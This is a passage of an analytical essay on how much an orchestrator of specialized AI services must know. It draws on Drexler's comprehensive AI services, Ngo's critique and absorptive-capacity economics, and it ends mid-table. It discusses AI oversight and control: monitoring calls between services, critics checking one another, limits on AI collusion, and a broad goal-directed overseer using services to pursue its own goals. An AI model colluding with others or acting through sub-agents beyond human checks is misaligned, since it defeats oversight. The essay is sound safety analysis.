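# Absorptive capacity and how broadly competent an orchestrator of specialized AI services must be

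## What an orchestrator of specialized AI services does, and why its breadth matters

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded kind of task on request, such as translating a contract or estimating the load a steel beam can carry. A specialist is a service that does one kind of work well. Most sizable jobs need several specialists and an orchestrator, the component that divides the job, assigns the parts, reads the results and combines them.

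Researchers disagree about how much an orchestrator has to know about the fields it draws on. The question matters for AI safety because one proposal for making very capable AI safe is to divide capabilities among many narrow services and never build a single system that can do everything. The proposal looks weaker if the orchestrator has to understand everything anyway. A theory about companies gives some reason to think it does. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that a firm can use outside knowledge only if it already has related knowledge. They called the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.

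### A chemical plant with three services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) mentions developing a chemical-processing system as a job that needs coordination across unrelated fields. Suppose a company wants to build a plant that makes an industrial solvent, and gives the design work to an orchestrator that can call on three specialized services, one each for chemistry, mechanical engineering and finance.

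The orchestrator asks the chemistry service for a way to make the solvent. The service returns a reaction with an excellent yield at high pressure and notes that the product stream carries some water and a little hydrogen chloride. The orchestrator sends the pressure and temperature, but not the note, to the mechanical engineering service, which sizes a stainless steel reactor. It then sends the equipment list to the finance service, which reports a healthy return. Each service has answered its request correctly, but the design is bad because hydrogen chloride and water form hydrochloric acid, which corrodes stainless steel.

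An orchestrator that knew a little about corrosion would have caught this. It would have passed the note on, learned that the reactor needs a costly nickel alloy, seen the return collapse, and asked the chemistry service for a route with a lower yield and a cleaner stream. The orchestrator wouldn't need that knowledge if the mechanical engineering service rejected any request that didn't list every substance in the stream. It would then only have to copy one service's output into another service's form. Much of the disagreement about orchestrators is over how often a form like that is enough.

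*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this layout as a hub with spokes, in which a central agent delegates tasks, collects the results and integrates them. The specialists generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides the work badly or chooses a specialist poorly, the mistake affects everything downstream. In the plant, the mechanical engineering service never received the note, so it could not act on it.

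Developers already build software this way. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the orchestrator as one of the patterns in the software that turns AI models into working agents, typically for coding, research and automation. Coordination lets such software handle a wider range of problems, but safety design takes more work and the system is harder to understand because more components are involved.

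### Comprehensive AI services and the safety case for splitting

Drexler takes the idea much further in a model he calls comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In CAIS, general ability belongs to a growing pool of services, some of which design, train and test new ones. If the plant needs an expert in waste-water microbes and no service has that expertise, development services produce one that does. Drexler was arguing against the view that very capable AI will arrive as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that learns anything, improves itself and pursues goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk that shares its title with his report, he explains that "comprehensive" has the same role in CAIS as "general" has in AGI, but doesn't suggest an agent. CAIS still includes agents, such as self-driving cars, but they are products with bounded jobs.

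Most of the safety benefits that Drexler expects from splitting capabilities up fall under four headings.

- Each service has a bounded task. If developers reward the chemistry service for a good reaction route delivered within the hour, then effects on the world next year earn it nothing, and training does not select for them. If developers also count computing power as a cost, training tends to squeeze out abilities that the task does not need. Drexler compares this with vehicle design, where the demands of racing rule out room for a load of passengers.
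- Developers can limit information and resources at each boundary. A component cannot pass on what it never had, and this holds even when nobody understands its inner workings. The finance service can price the plant without learning what the plant makes. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, adds that developers can restart a service from the same saved state for every job, so that it accumulates nothing from one job to the next. He concedes that it may be very hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge.
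- People can watch the exchanges between parts. The parts may be opaque, but an overseer can log which services call on which others. Drexler imagines a system for organizing food production that starts using services for making neurotoxins, which might set off a warning. The chemical plant is a harder case. A question about how poisonous a vapour is could belong to an ordinary safety study, so whoever reads the log needs some chemistry too.
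- Independent parts can check one another. One service proposes a reactor, and two others with different training look for faults in it. Drexler argues that AI systems will find it harder to collude as their number grows and as their knowledge, circumstances and roles diverge, and that a single dissenting critic could be enough to spoil a deception.

As Drexler wrote in 2015, safe components can make up a risky system, and the techniques he proposed cannot ensure safety on their own. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on whatever joins the components. The four benefits apply less well to the orchestrator than to a specialist, because its task is the whole plant and it receives results from every service. It also writes the requests that a human overseer would inspect, and it may be the component that decides whether to act when a critic finds fault with the reactor.

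### The argument for a broad orchestrator, and who denies what

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed this point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo grants for the sake of argument that developers have plenty of bounded, effective services, but he thinks combining them to do well at new tasks would still take a broad understanding of the world. An overseer with that understanding may be dangerous, because if it has goals it can use the services to pursue them. His wider objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

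Ngo says only that combining the services "seems" to need breadth. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would supply a reason, though it is about firms, not software.

1. Using outside knowledge takes prior related knowledge, meaning knowledge in or near the same field.
2. A specialist's output is outside knowledge to the orchestrator.
3. The services in a comprehensive system span all fields.
4. So the orchestrator needs related knowledge in all fields, which is to say that it must be broad.
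5. A broad planner that acts in the world is the very thing that people split capabilities up to avoid.

If all five hold, and the orchestrator plans and acts, a system of services has something close to an all-round agent at its centre, and dividing the system into services improves safety less than it seemed to.

People who think a fairly ignorant coordinator is good enough have to reject or weaken premise 1 or premise 2. Suppose the finance service reports that the plant will return 4 percent a year and that the company pays 9 percent for its capital. Seeing that the plant loses money takes almost no knowledge of finance, because the service has already shaped its answer to what the user needs to decide. Knowledge in this form (targeted knowledge) may hardly count as "outside", or may require so little related knowledge that premise 1 stops mattering. Drexler similarly writes that the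 knowledge needed to manage a chemical-processing system has only limited overlap with the knowledge central to the tasks being managed. Believers in premise 1 would answer him with cases like the corrosion note, which the chemistry service did report but which was useless to a reader that could not tell why it mattered.

Premise 3 is true of CAIS more or less by definition, but it may not apply to any particular orchestrator. The one designing the plant draws on three fields and doesn't need competence in unrelated ones such as poetry. Drexler assumes that no single service will need every competence in the pool. If so, a company could run many orchestrators of moderate breadth. Ngo has in mind an overseer that combines services for arbitrary tasks. Whether anyone would want such an overseer when narrower orchestrators are available is a question about demand as much as about knowledge.

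The step to line 4 also treats the orchestrator as one component, but it might be several. Drexler describes dividing a task into narrower subtasks as a specialty in its own right, which suggests that planning, routing and reviewing services could share the orchestrator's work, each with a bounded job. Ngo anticipates this reply and answers that the real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer competes with an undivided one. He doubts that it competes well, because many complex tasks cannot be divided cleanly. His example is writing his own post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how to divide that work among services.

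One can also accept everything up to line 4 and reject premise 5, agreeing that the orchestrator must be broad but denying that the danger comes from its breadth. Drexler gives this defence as well. He points to machine translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives but remains a bounded task. His case therefore succeeds if the orchestrator either does not have to be broad or is broad but harmless. Ngo accepts that many services can be bounded in this way, but he thinks an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale is different, since it would probably have to work over arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. He too makes the danger conditional, saying that the overseer is a threat if it is goal-oriented.

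### Breadth, depth, size and authority

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "broad", which can cover four different properties of a system.

Breadth is the range of fields a system knows about, and depth is how much it knows within one of them. To handle the corrosion note, the orchestrator needed to know one fact about acids and steel, but it did not need to be able to devise the reaction or calculate the thickness of the reactor wall. Premises 1 to 3 support a conclusion about breadth but do not settle how deep the related knowledge must go in each field. A system with slight knowledge of forty fields and a system with expert knowledge of all forty would both count as broad, but they would be very different orchestrators. Ngo describes the overseer he fears as having superhuman planning ability as well as knowledge of the world, which is much more than premise 1 requires.

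A model's breadth is also distinct from its size, which engineers usually measure in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Drexler cites a Google translation model that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the version built for a single pair, and with quality reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. He also cites a later Google design that had 137 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many, but still did only language tasks, including translation. In practice breadth and size often go together, because developers mostly get breadth by training large models on text from every field. But a small orchestrator could still be broad, and we can't infer what an orchestrator can do with a budget from its parameter count alone.

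That depends on authority, meaning what a system may do in the world: order a reactor, sign a contract, move money. Lines 1 to 4 are only about knowledge, while premise 5 is about a planner that acts, so the argument needs a further reason to think that whoever coordinates the work will also hold the authority. Drexler thinks the coordinator need not hold it. The ideal translator in his talk knows everything about the world and about human beings, but only turns one string of characters into another. For high-level planning, he expects human decision makers to keep their power and ask for options with different trade-offs. The solvent company's orchestrator could likewise give three plant designs to the company's engineers, who would choose one and place the orders themselves.

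*AOrchestra* (2026) shows one way to build the separation into software. The system describes every agent, including the orchestrator, by four items: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. An agent's general knowledge comes largely from the model and its power to act comes from the tools, so a designer can change either without changing the other. The orchestrator has only two tools, one for delegating work to a sub-agent and one for finishing, and it never acts on its environment directly. However, its sub-agents do act on its instructions. If the solvent company's orchestrator cannot order the reactor itself but can tell a purchasing service to order it, the reactor will still arrive unless a person or another service checks the request first.

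## Absorptive capacity: why using outside knowledge takes related knowledge

The first premise of the argument for a broad orchestrator is that using outside knowledge takes prior related knowledge. This premise began as a claim about company laboratories. Economists had mostly thought of research and development (R&D) as a way to produce new information. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argued that firms also do R&D to learn from competitors and from university and government laboratories. A year later, *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) explained why learning might depend on prior related knowledge in both individuals and organizations. Most of what is relevant to orchestrators comes from the second paper.

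They define absorptive capacity as the ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it to commercial ends. A firm or an orchestrator can have one of these three abilities and lack the others. The solvent plant's orchestrator fails at the first if it doesn't notice that the note about hydrogen chloride matters. It fails at the second if it notices but can't work out what the acid will do to stainless steel, and at the third if it understands the problem but can't change the design accordingly.

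Cohen and Levinthal use "prior related knowledge" for anything from basic skills and a shared language to the latest scientific developments in a field. If basic skills and a shared language are enough, the first premise is hard to deny and not very worrying, since any orchestrator that can read a chemist's report has some related knowledge. But if the premise requires knowing the latest developments, the orchestrator would have to be something like an expert in every field. The theory doesn't specify how much knowledge is needed, though some parts of it suggest more and others less.

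### Evidence from memory and learning

Cohen and Levinthal's argument starts with individuals. They cite psychologists who hold that people remember new things by linking them to concepts they already have, so a person who knows many concepts in a field learns new ones there more easily. Hearing a word repeatedly does not teach it to someone who lacks the concept it names. People can also take in a fact but not use it because they lack the context to understand it, which is close to what happened with the note about hydrogen chloride.

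The clearest example comes from programming. In 1984 John Anderson, Robert Farrell and Ron Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, in part because they better understood various programming concepts. The two languages look very different, so the Pascal students presumably benefited more from shared concepts than from shared notation. A year later Peter Pirolli and Anderson found that almost all students wrote new programs by analogy with example programs, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

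Psychologists have disagreed about what experience of this kind adds. Some call it "learning to learn", implying that practice improves the learning process itself. William Estes suspected that experienced learners may just have less left to learn. Evidence about human memory applies only weakly to AI models, because they don't store facts the way students do. But Estes's explanation is the more useful of the two for thinking about software, because a model also has less to work out about a new report if it already has the background knowledge.

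Cohen and Levinthal also conclude that when people can't predict which field useful information will come from, a varied background makes that information more likely to connect with something they already know. This supports breadth most strongly for Ngo's overseer of arbitrary tasks, and much less for an orchestrator that can predict which fields its information will come from.

### Where a firm keeps its absorptive capacity

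A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can absorb, because information that enters in one place often has to be used in another. Some firms rely on gatekeepers, people who follow outside developments and translate them into terms their colleagues understand. Cohen and Levinthal think gatekeepers are most useful when the staff would have trouble understanding the outside material. When the material is close to their own work, staff can mostly read it themselves, although a gatekeeper may still save them the trouble of monitoring it.

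Relying on gatekeepers has two drawbacks. First, when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, nobody knows in advance where in the firm new information will be useful. A single gatekeeper is then a poor judge of whom to tell, and the firm does better to expose many of its people to outside information. Second, the group doesn't understand something just because its gatekeeper does. The people who receive the gatekeeper's translation also need some background, and may need a lot if their specialties are far apart.

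An orchestrator in a hub-and-spoke layout is a gatekeeper for every specialist, so both drawbacks apply to it. If the plant's chemistry service had sent its full report to every other service, the mechanical engineering service would probably have noticed the problem itself, and the orchestrator would not have needed to know about corrosion. Such sharing follows Cohen and Levinthal's advice about exposure, but it conflicts with one of Drexler's safety measures, which is to limit what each service learns.

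If people in a firm all share one specialized language, they communicate easily, but they may become unable to understand ideas expressed any other way. In the extreme, they reject ideas because they come from outside, which managers call the not-invented-here syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal mention a finding by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen that project groups talk less to outsiders the longer they stay together. But if people share too little, they can't pass on what they know. On this view, the best arrangement is partial overlap, in which colleagues have enough knowledge in common to communicate but each also knows useful things the others don't.

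Cohen and Levinthal therefore place absorptive capacity in the links across "a mosaic of individual capabilities", rather than in any one person. Those links depend partly on people knowing who knows what, who can help with which problem, and who could exploit new information. This knowledge may be much easier to acquire than knowledge of the subjects themselves. Someone who doesn't understand acids can still know that Maria in the materials group does.

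The argument about orchestrators depends on where one draws the boundary of the "firm". If the orchestrator is the firm and the services are outside suppliers, the orchestrator needs related knowledge in each supplier's field. If the whole system is the firm, the services are its departments, and the system already contains knowledge of chemistry, engineering and finance. The theory then requires overlap between components that have to communicate with each other, but not a single component that overlaps with all the others. Several services sharing the orchestrator's work could meet that requirement.

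However, the theory also limits how finely knowledge can be divided among people. Cohen and Levinthal say that some diversity of knowledge has to exist within the same person, and that this breadth "cannot be superficial to be effective". Their example is the Japanese practice of moving research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time. This part of the theory counts most strongly against a coordinator that knows only one fact about each of forty fields.

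They also doubt that firms can buy absorptive capacity by hiring staff, paying consultants or acquiring another company. Some of the knowledge that makes outside expertise useful is about the firm's own routines, its odd requirements and what its other departments can do. Denis Lee and Allen found that newly hired technical staff take considerable time to integrate, especially in product and process development. By the same reasoning, a company can't get a good plant design only by hiring better chemists, or by calling a better chemistry service, if the system lacks information about what the company needs from the plant. But an orchestrator can have plenty of this knowledge about the customer with little knowledge of chemistry.

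### Lockout

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge becomes. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout and give two reasons for it. First, the firm no longer understands the early signs that a technology is becoming important, so it has no reason to revise its low opinion of the field. Second, each stage of learning builds on the last, so catching up gets more expensive the longer the firm waits. Even if the firm eventually notices the opportunity, it may rationally decide that catching up costs too much.

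*Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* develops the first reason. In its model, absorptive capacity also helps a firm predict technical advances, and the paper analyses how much a monopolist would invest in it, first without a new entrant and then with one. The 1990 paper describes a related trap. A firm that does little research notices few opportunities, so it sets itself modest goals and continues to do little research. The trap is hard to escape because a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge its value. The calculator industry may be an example of the general difficulty, since a number of firms left the business when it moved from electromechanical to electronic devices.

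Catching up is probably easier for software than for a research staff that took ten years to assemble, since a company can replace an orchestrator with a newer model. But an orchestrator that lacks knowledge of what a new kind of service is good for won't call it, and its users may never learn what they missed.

### The model in one equation

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm gets technical knowledge from its own R&D and from whatever it manages to absorb from competitors and from outside its industry. For a firm labelled i, this comes to

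z_i = M_i + γ_i(θ·ΣM_j + T)

where

- z_i is the firm's technical knowledge, which increases its profits;
- M_i is the firm's own R&D;
- ΣM_j is the R&D of all the other firms in the industry, added together;
- θ is the share of that R&D that spills out to where others could use it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all);
- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities;
- γ_i is absorptive capacity, the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the firm can use, also between 0 and 1.

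In this equation, the firm's own R&D adds to its knowledge directly through M_i and also raises γ_i, which determines how much the firm gains from others' knowledge. The quantity β represents how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. As β rises, γ_i falls, but each extra unit of the firm's own R&D raises γ_i by more.

The model does not specify the form of γ, so suppose for illustration that γ = M^β, a form chosen to simplify the arithmetic and not taken from Cohen and Levinthal. Suppose also that the outside pool, θ·ΣM_j + T, is 2, and that the firm doubles its own R&D from 0.25 to 0.5.

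| | Own R&D (M) | Fraction absorbed (γ) | Outside knowledge used (2γ) | Total (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn (β = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| | 0.50 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.914 |
| Easy to learn (β = 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.871 | 1.741 | 1.991 |
| | 0.50 | 0.933 | 1.866 | 2.366 |

When learning is hard, doubling R&D adds about 0.66 to the firm's knowledge. Of this, 0.25 is the new R&D and 0.41 is outside knowledge that the firm could not use before. When learning is easy, doubling R&D adds about 0.37, and only 0.12 of that is newly usable outside knowledge. The firm with the easy material knows more in total, but it gains less from more R&D because it could already use most of the outside knowledge.

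As a rough analogy, M is what an orchestrator knows about chemistry, and the pool is what the chemistry service could tell it. An orchestrator with very little knowledge, M = 0.01, can use 63 percent of what the service offers if β = 0.1, but only 10 percent if β = 0.5. This gives a fair picture of the disagreement about orchestrators, since someone who thinks an orchestrator that knows little is good enough is in effect saying that β is low for most services.

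In the model, more outside knowledge makes the firm's own knowledge more valuable, because γ multiplies the whole pool. If the pool doubles to 4, the same increase in M adds 1.08 in the hard case, up from 0.66, and 0.50 in the easy case, up from 0.37. So a richer market of services gives an orchestrator more reason to learn rather than less, unless the services are so easy to use that there is nothing to gain by learning.

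Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restate the 1989 model in different notation and criticize two of its assumptions. The first is that the fraction of outside knowledge a firm absorbs depends on its own R&D but not on how much outside knowledge there is. Someone with a fixed amount of background can probably use a larger share of ten reports than of ten thousand, and an orchestrator with a growing catalogue of services would face the same problem. The second is that extra R&D always raises absorptive capacity more when the material is harder. Leahy and Neary accept this where learning is fairly easy, but they point out that it can't hold at every level of difficulty, because a little more study barely helps when material is nearly impossible to absorb.

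They also prove, under more general assumptions, that the need to absorb outside knowledge lowers the value of other firms' R&D relative to a firm's own. In the illustrative example, starting from M = 0.25, a unit of outside knowledge is worth about half as much as a unit of the firm's own when learning is easy, and about a sixth as much when learning is hard. If the same holds for AI, a company would lose part of the benefit of splitting capabilities across services when their output is hard to use, and would have a stronger incentive to put the knowledge in the orchestrator.

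### Targeted knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal list several things that make outside knowledge hard to use. Learning is harder when the knowledge is complex, when each finding in a field builds on earlier ones, when findings arrive quickly, or when people know how to do things that they can't write down. Knowledge is easier to absorb when it is already targeted to the user's needs, and this factor matters most for the outputs of AI services. University laboratories doing basic research produce less targeted knowledge than contract research laboratories and suppliers do.

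In the extreme case, where a firm can assimilate outside knowledge without any specialized expertise, its own R&D has no effect on its absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal also expect an innovation to spread faster when its makers have built it completely into equipment than when buyers have to supply complementary expertise. Their example is user-friendly computers. Similarly, a company that buys a machine containing a new alloy benefits from the alloy without employing a metallurgist.

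An AI service that returns a finished answer looks much more like an equipment supplier than a university. This is a serious problem for citing absorptive capacity as proof that orchestrators must be broadly competent, because the theory's exception for such suppliers covers much of what AI services are for.

It does not cover everything they do, though. A supplier can shape knowledge to a customer's needs only if the supplier knows those needs or the customer can state them. The solvent plant's chemistry service had no information about the steel, and the orchestrator lacked the knowledge to mention it. A good request form would have supplied the missing information, but its designer would have needed to know about corrosion. Targeting often changes where and when the related knowledge is needed. That can still save a lot of work, because one good form may serve thousands of orchestrators.

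### What the statistical test found

Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on American manufacturing. Their data on R&D spending covered 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business from 1975 to 1977. They combined this with a survey of R&D laboratory managers by Richard Levin and colleagues. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to technical progress in their line of business. They also rated the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers.

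The test is based on the idea that if R&D helps firms learn, they should do more of it where there is more to learn and where learning is harder. Basic sciences such as physics and chemistry usually produce less targeted knowledge than applied ones such as metallurgy and medical science, so firms should find it harder to learn from them. Firms should therefore spend a larger share of their sales revenue on R&D when managers say a basic science is highly relevant to their industry, and this increase should be larger than for an applied science.

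The coefficient was larger for the basic sciences (0.189) than for the applied sciences (−0.080). Since the researchers measured R&D as a percentage of sales, one more point of relevance for a basic science went with about 0.19 percentage points more R&D, and one more point for an applied science went with about 0.08 percentage points less. Both figures come from a regression on the 1,302 units that did some R&D. The difference between basic and applied was statistically significant at the 1 percent level under all three methods the researchers tried, one of which used all 1,719 units.

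Computer science was an exception, because it was classed as an applied science but its results resembled those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this was because the field was advancing so fast, which made it harder to keep up with. They had already listed speed as a source of difficulty, so the explanation is not arbitrary, but they applied it to computer science after seeing the result.

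They also ranked four outside sources by how targeted they expected each one's knowledge to be. Universities were associated with the most R&D, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. This matches the predicted order, but only some of the differences between adjacent sources were statistically significant, and those only under some of the methods.

Firms' spending in these results is consistent with the idea that they do R&D partly to learn. The results do not show directly that firms without related knowledge fail to use outside knowledge, because nobody measured how well firms used it. Cohen and Levinthal also had no direct measure of ease of learning, so they inferred it from whether a science was basic or applied and from their own ranking of knowledge sources. Industries close to basic science might also spend more on R&D because discoveries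 there are worth more. Cohen and Levinthal note that an advance in knowledge is worth far more in semiconductors than in steel. The evidence is decent support for a theory of why firms spend money on research, but it is at most suggestive about what an orchestrator has to know. The ranking treats equipment suppliers as easier to learn from than universities, which gives some support to the case for a thin coordinator.

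The test also suggests that outside knowledge and a firm's own knowledge can reinforce each other. When Cohen and Levinthal looked at chemicals and electrical equipment separately, R&D rose as more knowledge leaked between competitors. Economists had expected a firm to do less R&D if rivals could copy the results. Cohen and Levinthal caution that this was not a direct test of the model.

### Later evidence, and capacity relative to a teacher

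Leahy and Neary list later studies of industries in thirteen OECD countries, of individual firms and of drug companies, and read them all as support for absorptive capacity. They consider a 1998 study by Katharine Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive, because she used one data set to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure spillovers. She found that the innovators' exports responded more to other firms' R&D.

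Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, discuss two opposing forces on a country far behind the technological frontier. It gains more each time it adopts a technology from abroad, because each adoption is a bigger jump. But it may lack the skilled workers it needs to adopt the technology, and the further behind it is, the more of them it may need. Whether a poor country catches up or stagnates depends on which force is stronger. An orchestrator that knows little faces a similar tension. It gains the most from calling a specialist, because it can do so little by itself, but it is also the least able to tell what to do with the answer.

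*Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (Volberda, Foss and Lyles, 2009) recounts how Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin changed what "related" means in the theory. In 1998 they argued that how much a firm can learn depends on who is teaching it, so it has no single level of absorptive capacity. They studied R&D alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, treating one partner as the student and the other as the teacher, and tested whether similar knowledge and organizational practices helped the student learn. Firms whose basic scientific knowledge was similar to their partners' reported learning more.

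If that carries over, how broad an orchestrator must be depends partly on the services it uses. It might work well with a chemistry service that reports results in familiar units, states its assumptions and flags anything unusual, and badly with an equally skilled service that does none of this. Developers could then improve the match by changing the service and leaving the orchestrator as it is. Companies can do some of this with human suppliers, but a developer who controls both the orchestrator and the service has much more freedom.

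The match might also have little to do with R&D. Lim (2000), in an MIT doctoral thesis, describes several ways firms develop absorptive capacity, including connections with the outside scientific community, and finds that it varies with the industry, the scientific area and how far a technology has developed. A firm with good contacts can ask them questions. Asking is also easy for an orchestrator that can send the chemistry service a follow-up question within seconds, provided it has some idea that there is something to ask.

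### How well researchers have measured the concept

Absorptive capacity became one of the most popular ideas in management research without becoming more precise. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 published works cited it in the first twenty years, but says that the routines and processes that make up the capacity are still a black box, with very few exceptions. Mariano and Walter (2015), in *The construct of absorptive capacity in knowledge management and intellectual capital research*, reviewed 186 articles from eight journals and judged the concept largely underdeveloped in those fields.

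Volberda and colleagues report a harsher verdict from Lane, Balaji Koka and Seemantini Pathak, who concluded in 2006 that the concept had become "reified". They meant that researchers take absorptive capacity for granted as a thing firms have, without stating the assumptions behind it, and that this badly damages the validity of their studies. The definition has also changed. The 1990 paper defines absorptive capacity as three abilities, while Shaker Zahra and Gerard George proposed four in 2002, adding transformation, and later studies have used whichever version suited them.

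Measurement is the weakest point. Volberda and colleagues describe a study of drug companies that measured absorptive capacity by the number of patents, the number of new products and the firm's reputation. All three would be high in a firm that is good at inventing things, even if it never learned anything from outside. R&D spending unavoidably has the same flaw, because the theory holds that it produces both inventions and the ability to learn. A researcher who finds that firms with large laboratories do well can't easily tell which of the two helped.

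Volberda and colleagues also criticize researchers for neglecting causes other than prior knowledge, such as organizational structure, reward systems and the loss of key people. If structure matters as much as knowledge, strict request forms could replace some of the chemistry knowledge an orchestrator would otherwise need, though the literature on firms doesn't show how much.

### Does the theory cover buying a finished service?

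Cohen and Levinthal were explaining innovation. The firm in their equation learns in order to add to its own stock of technical knowledge. A company that orders a translation of a contract, however, wants the translation and doesn't expect to learn Portuguese. Their theory arguably doesn't address an orchestrator that only buys finished answers.

This objection succeeds against assimilation, one of the three abilities, because an orchestrator does not have to assimilate most of what a specialist knows. It never needs to understand why the reaction gives a good yield at high pressure, and if it did, there would be little reason to have a chemistry service. The theory of absorptive capacity therefore does not show that an orchestrator needs deep knowledge of every field.

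The other two abilities are harder to set aside. A buyer still has to recognize what is worth buying. Cohen and Levinthal mention in a footnote, following the economist Oliver Williamson, that markets for information often fail because the less informed party can't value what it wants to buy, and the better informed party tries to exploit this. The buyer faces this problem whether or not it wants to learn. It can reduce the problem with trials, references or a second opinion, but then it has to know which trials would be informative or whom to ask.

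The knowledge an orchestrator needs to apply an answer depends on the task. It needs almost none to pass a translated contract to the customer, but if it has to fit a reactor, a reaction and a budget together, it must use the services' answers to solve a problem of its own. Cohen and Levinthal argue that learning and problem solving need such similar preparation that there is little reason to separate them. On that view, the theory applies to an orchestrator that solves such problems, even though it is not trying to learn anything. They also come close to stating the argument for a broad orchestrator. They expect firms to develop absorptive capacity in each relevant field as their industry's technology draws on more fields, and they predict that car makers will do more research of their own as cars come to depend on microelectronics and ceramics.

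That prediction was a conjecture about firms that design complicated products using other people's specialties. Car makers buy finished components, so they are a better comparison for an orchestrator than a laboratory that reads journals. But a car maker, unlike an orchestrator, wants next year's car to be better than this year's. An orchestrator that repeatedly assembles the same kind of plant from familiar services may need much less related knowledge than one that has to use something nobody has used before.

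## Why engineering firms know more than they make

A systems integrator designs a product and assembles it from parts that other firms develop, so its job is much like an orchestrator's. It still has to understand the parts it buys, even though it could save money by employing nobody who knows its suppliers' fields. Some aircraft engine makers came close to doing that with one component and got bad results.

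In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied engine control systems and concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need more knowledge than their own production requires. A firm can therefore stop making a part and still need to understand it. This finding is probably the best real-world support for making an orchestrator broadly competent, because it comes from companies that buy finished components.

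### Engine controls

*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) describes the engine research. Prencipe studied the three largest makers of big jet engines, which together held about 90 percent of the world market, and anonymized them as Companies A, B and C. His evidence came from 27 interviews with engine makers and suppliers, trade publications, and US patents granted between 1977 and 1996, which he sorted by engine part.

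Early engine control systems were hydromechanical, working by moving parts and fluid pressure. Digital electronics began to replace them in the 1980s. The new systems took over functions that pilots had performed, and they interacted with more of the engine.

The three companies handled the change differently. Company A developed digital controls through a supplier it owned. It sold the supplier in 1996 but kept the ability to design the overall architecture of the controls, integrate the components and follow new developments in electronics. Company B always used a supplier within its own corporate group. Company C bought from independent suppliers and knew little about electronics. It was slower than its rivals to identify new developments in the field, and then it had trouble integrating the new technology into its engines.

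Company C responded by building up its own knowledge of digital electronics and, from 1990, setting up long-term research partnerships with university departments. After some delay it caught up, although its suppliers stayed independent. This suggests that it had fallen behind because it lacked knowledge, not because it didn't own its suppliers.

The patents give some idea of what Company C learned. The head of engine controls at a large engine maker sorted them by whether the abstract described the layout of a system or subsystem, what a system does, or what its parts physically look like. Company C had more patents on overall layout than its suppliers did, as expected of an integrator. It also held patents on what control systems do and on their physical parts, although according to Prencipe it had never designed or made any component of a control system. He concludes that it needed this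 knowledge to specify, assess and test what it bought.

For some hardware, Company C wrote a specification and left the rest to suppliers. For software, it wrote the core program that governs the engine, and set only the requirements for the programs that validate signals, detect faults and exchange data with the aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it designed no components. Company C seems to have kept its knowledge partly by continuing to make the most important part itself. Its involvement also varied between engine programmes. It might only define requirements in one to save money, then do most of the development in the next so that its engineers didn't lose the skill.

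### A stable interface that failed

An engine's external gearbox uses the engine's power to drive accessories such as pumps. Its technologies were well understood and stayed the same for about twenty years, so engineers could describe exactly how it should connect to the engine. Engine makers handed its design and manufacture to specialists, which was the right choice under most theories of outsourcing.

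In the early 1990s the engine makers launched new engines for the Boeing 777, which required more thrust than any earlier airliner engine had produced. The new engines' size had effects that neither the engine makers nor the gearbox suppliers could manage within the usual division of labour. Company B's engine performed well, but those of Companies A and C had gearbox trouble. In 1997 bearings seized for lack of lubrication, grounding the A330s of Cathay Pacific and Dragonair. In another case an airline suspended some transatlantic flights after detectors found debris from gearbox bearings.

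Prencipe's explanation is that Companies A and C had drastically cut their involvement in gearbox development and had not paid to maintain the knowledge they would need to fit a gearbox into a new engine. Company C's technical director told him that "we have lost the ability to integrate them". Company A's experience is more interesting for the design of orchestrators because it suggests that close contact with a specialist helps only if the integrator knows enough to use it. Its supplier had invested in the engine programme, and the two firms' development teams worked in the same place, but that wasn't enough.

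Three firms are too few to establish this. Company B knew more about gearboxes, but it also had a supplier inside its own group, and ownership alone might have prevented the trouble. Prencipe interviewed people from only one engine maker for each component, so his account of the other two relies on suppliers and published sources. The patent data don't settle the matter either. He used an index that divides a firm's share of the industry's patents in one field by its share across all fields. A firm with 20 percent of all patents and 22 percent of gearbox patents would score 1.1, meaning it specializes slightly in gearboxes.

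| | Gearboxes, 1977–86 | Gearboxes, 1987–96 | Controls, 1977–86 | Controls, 1987–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
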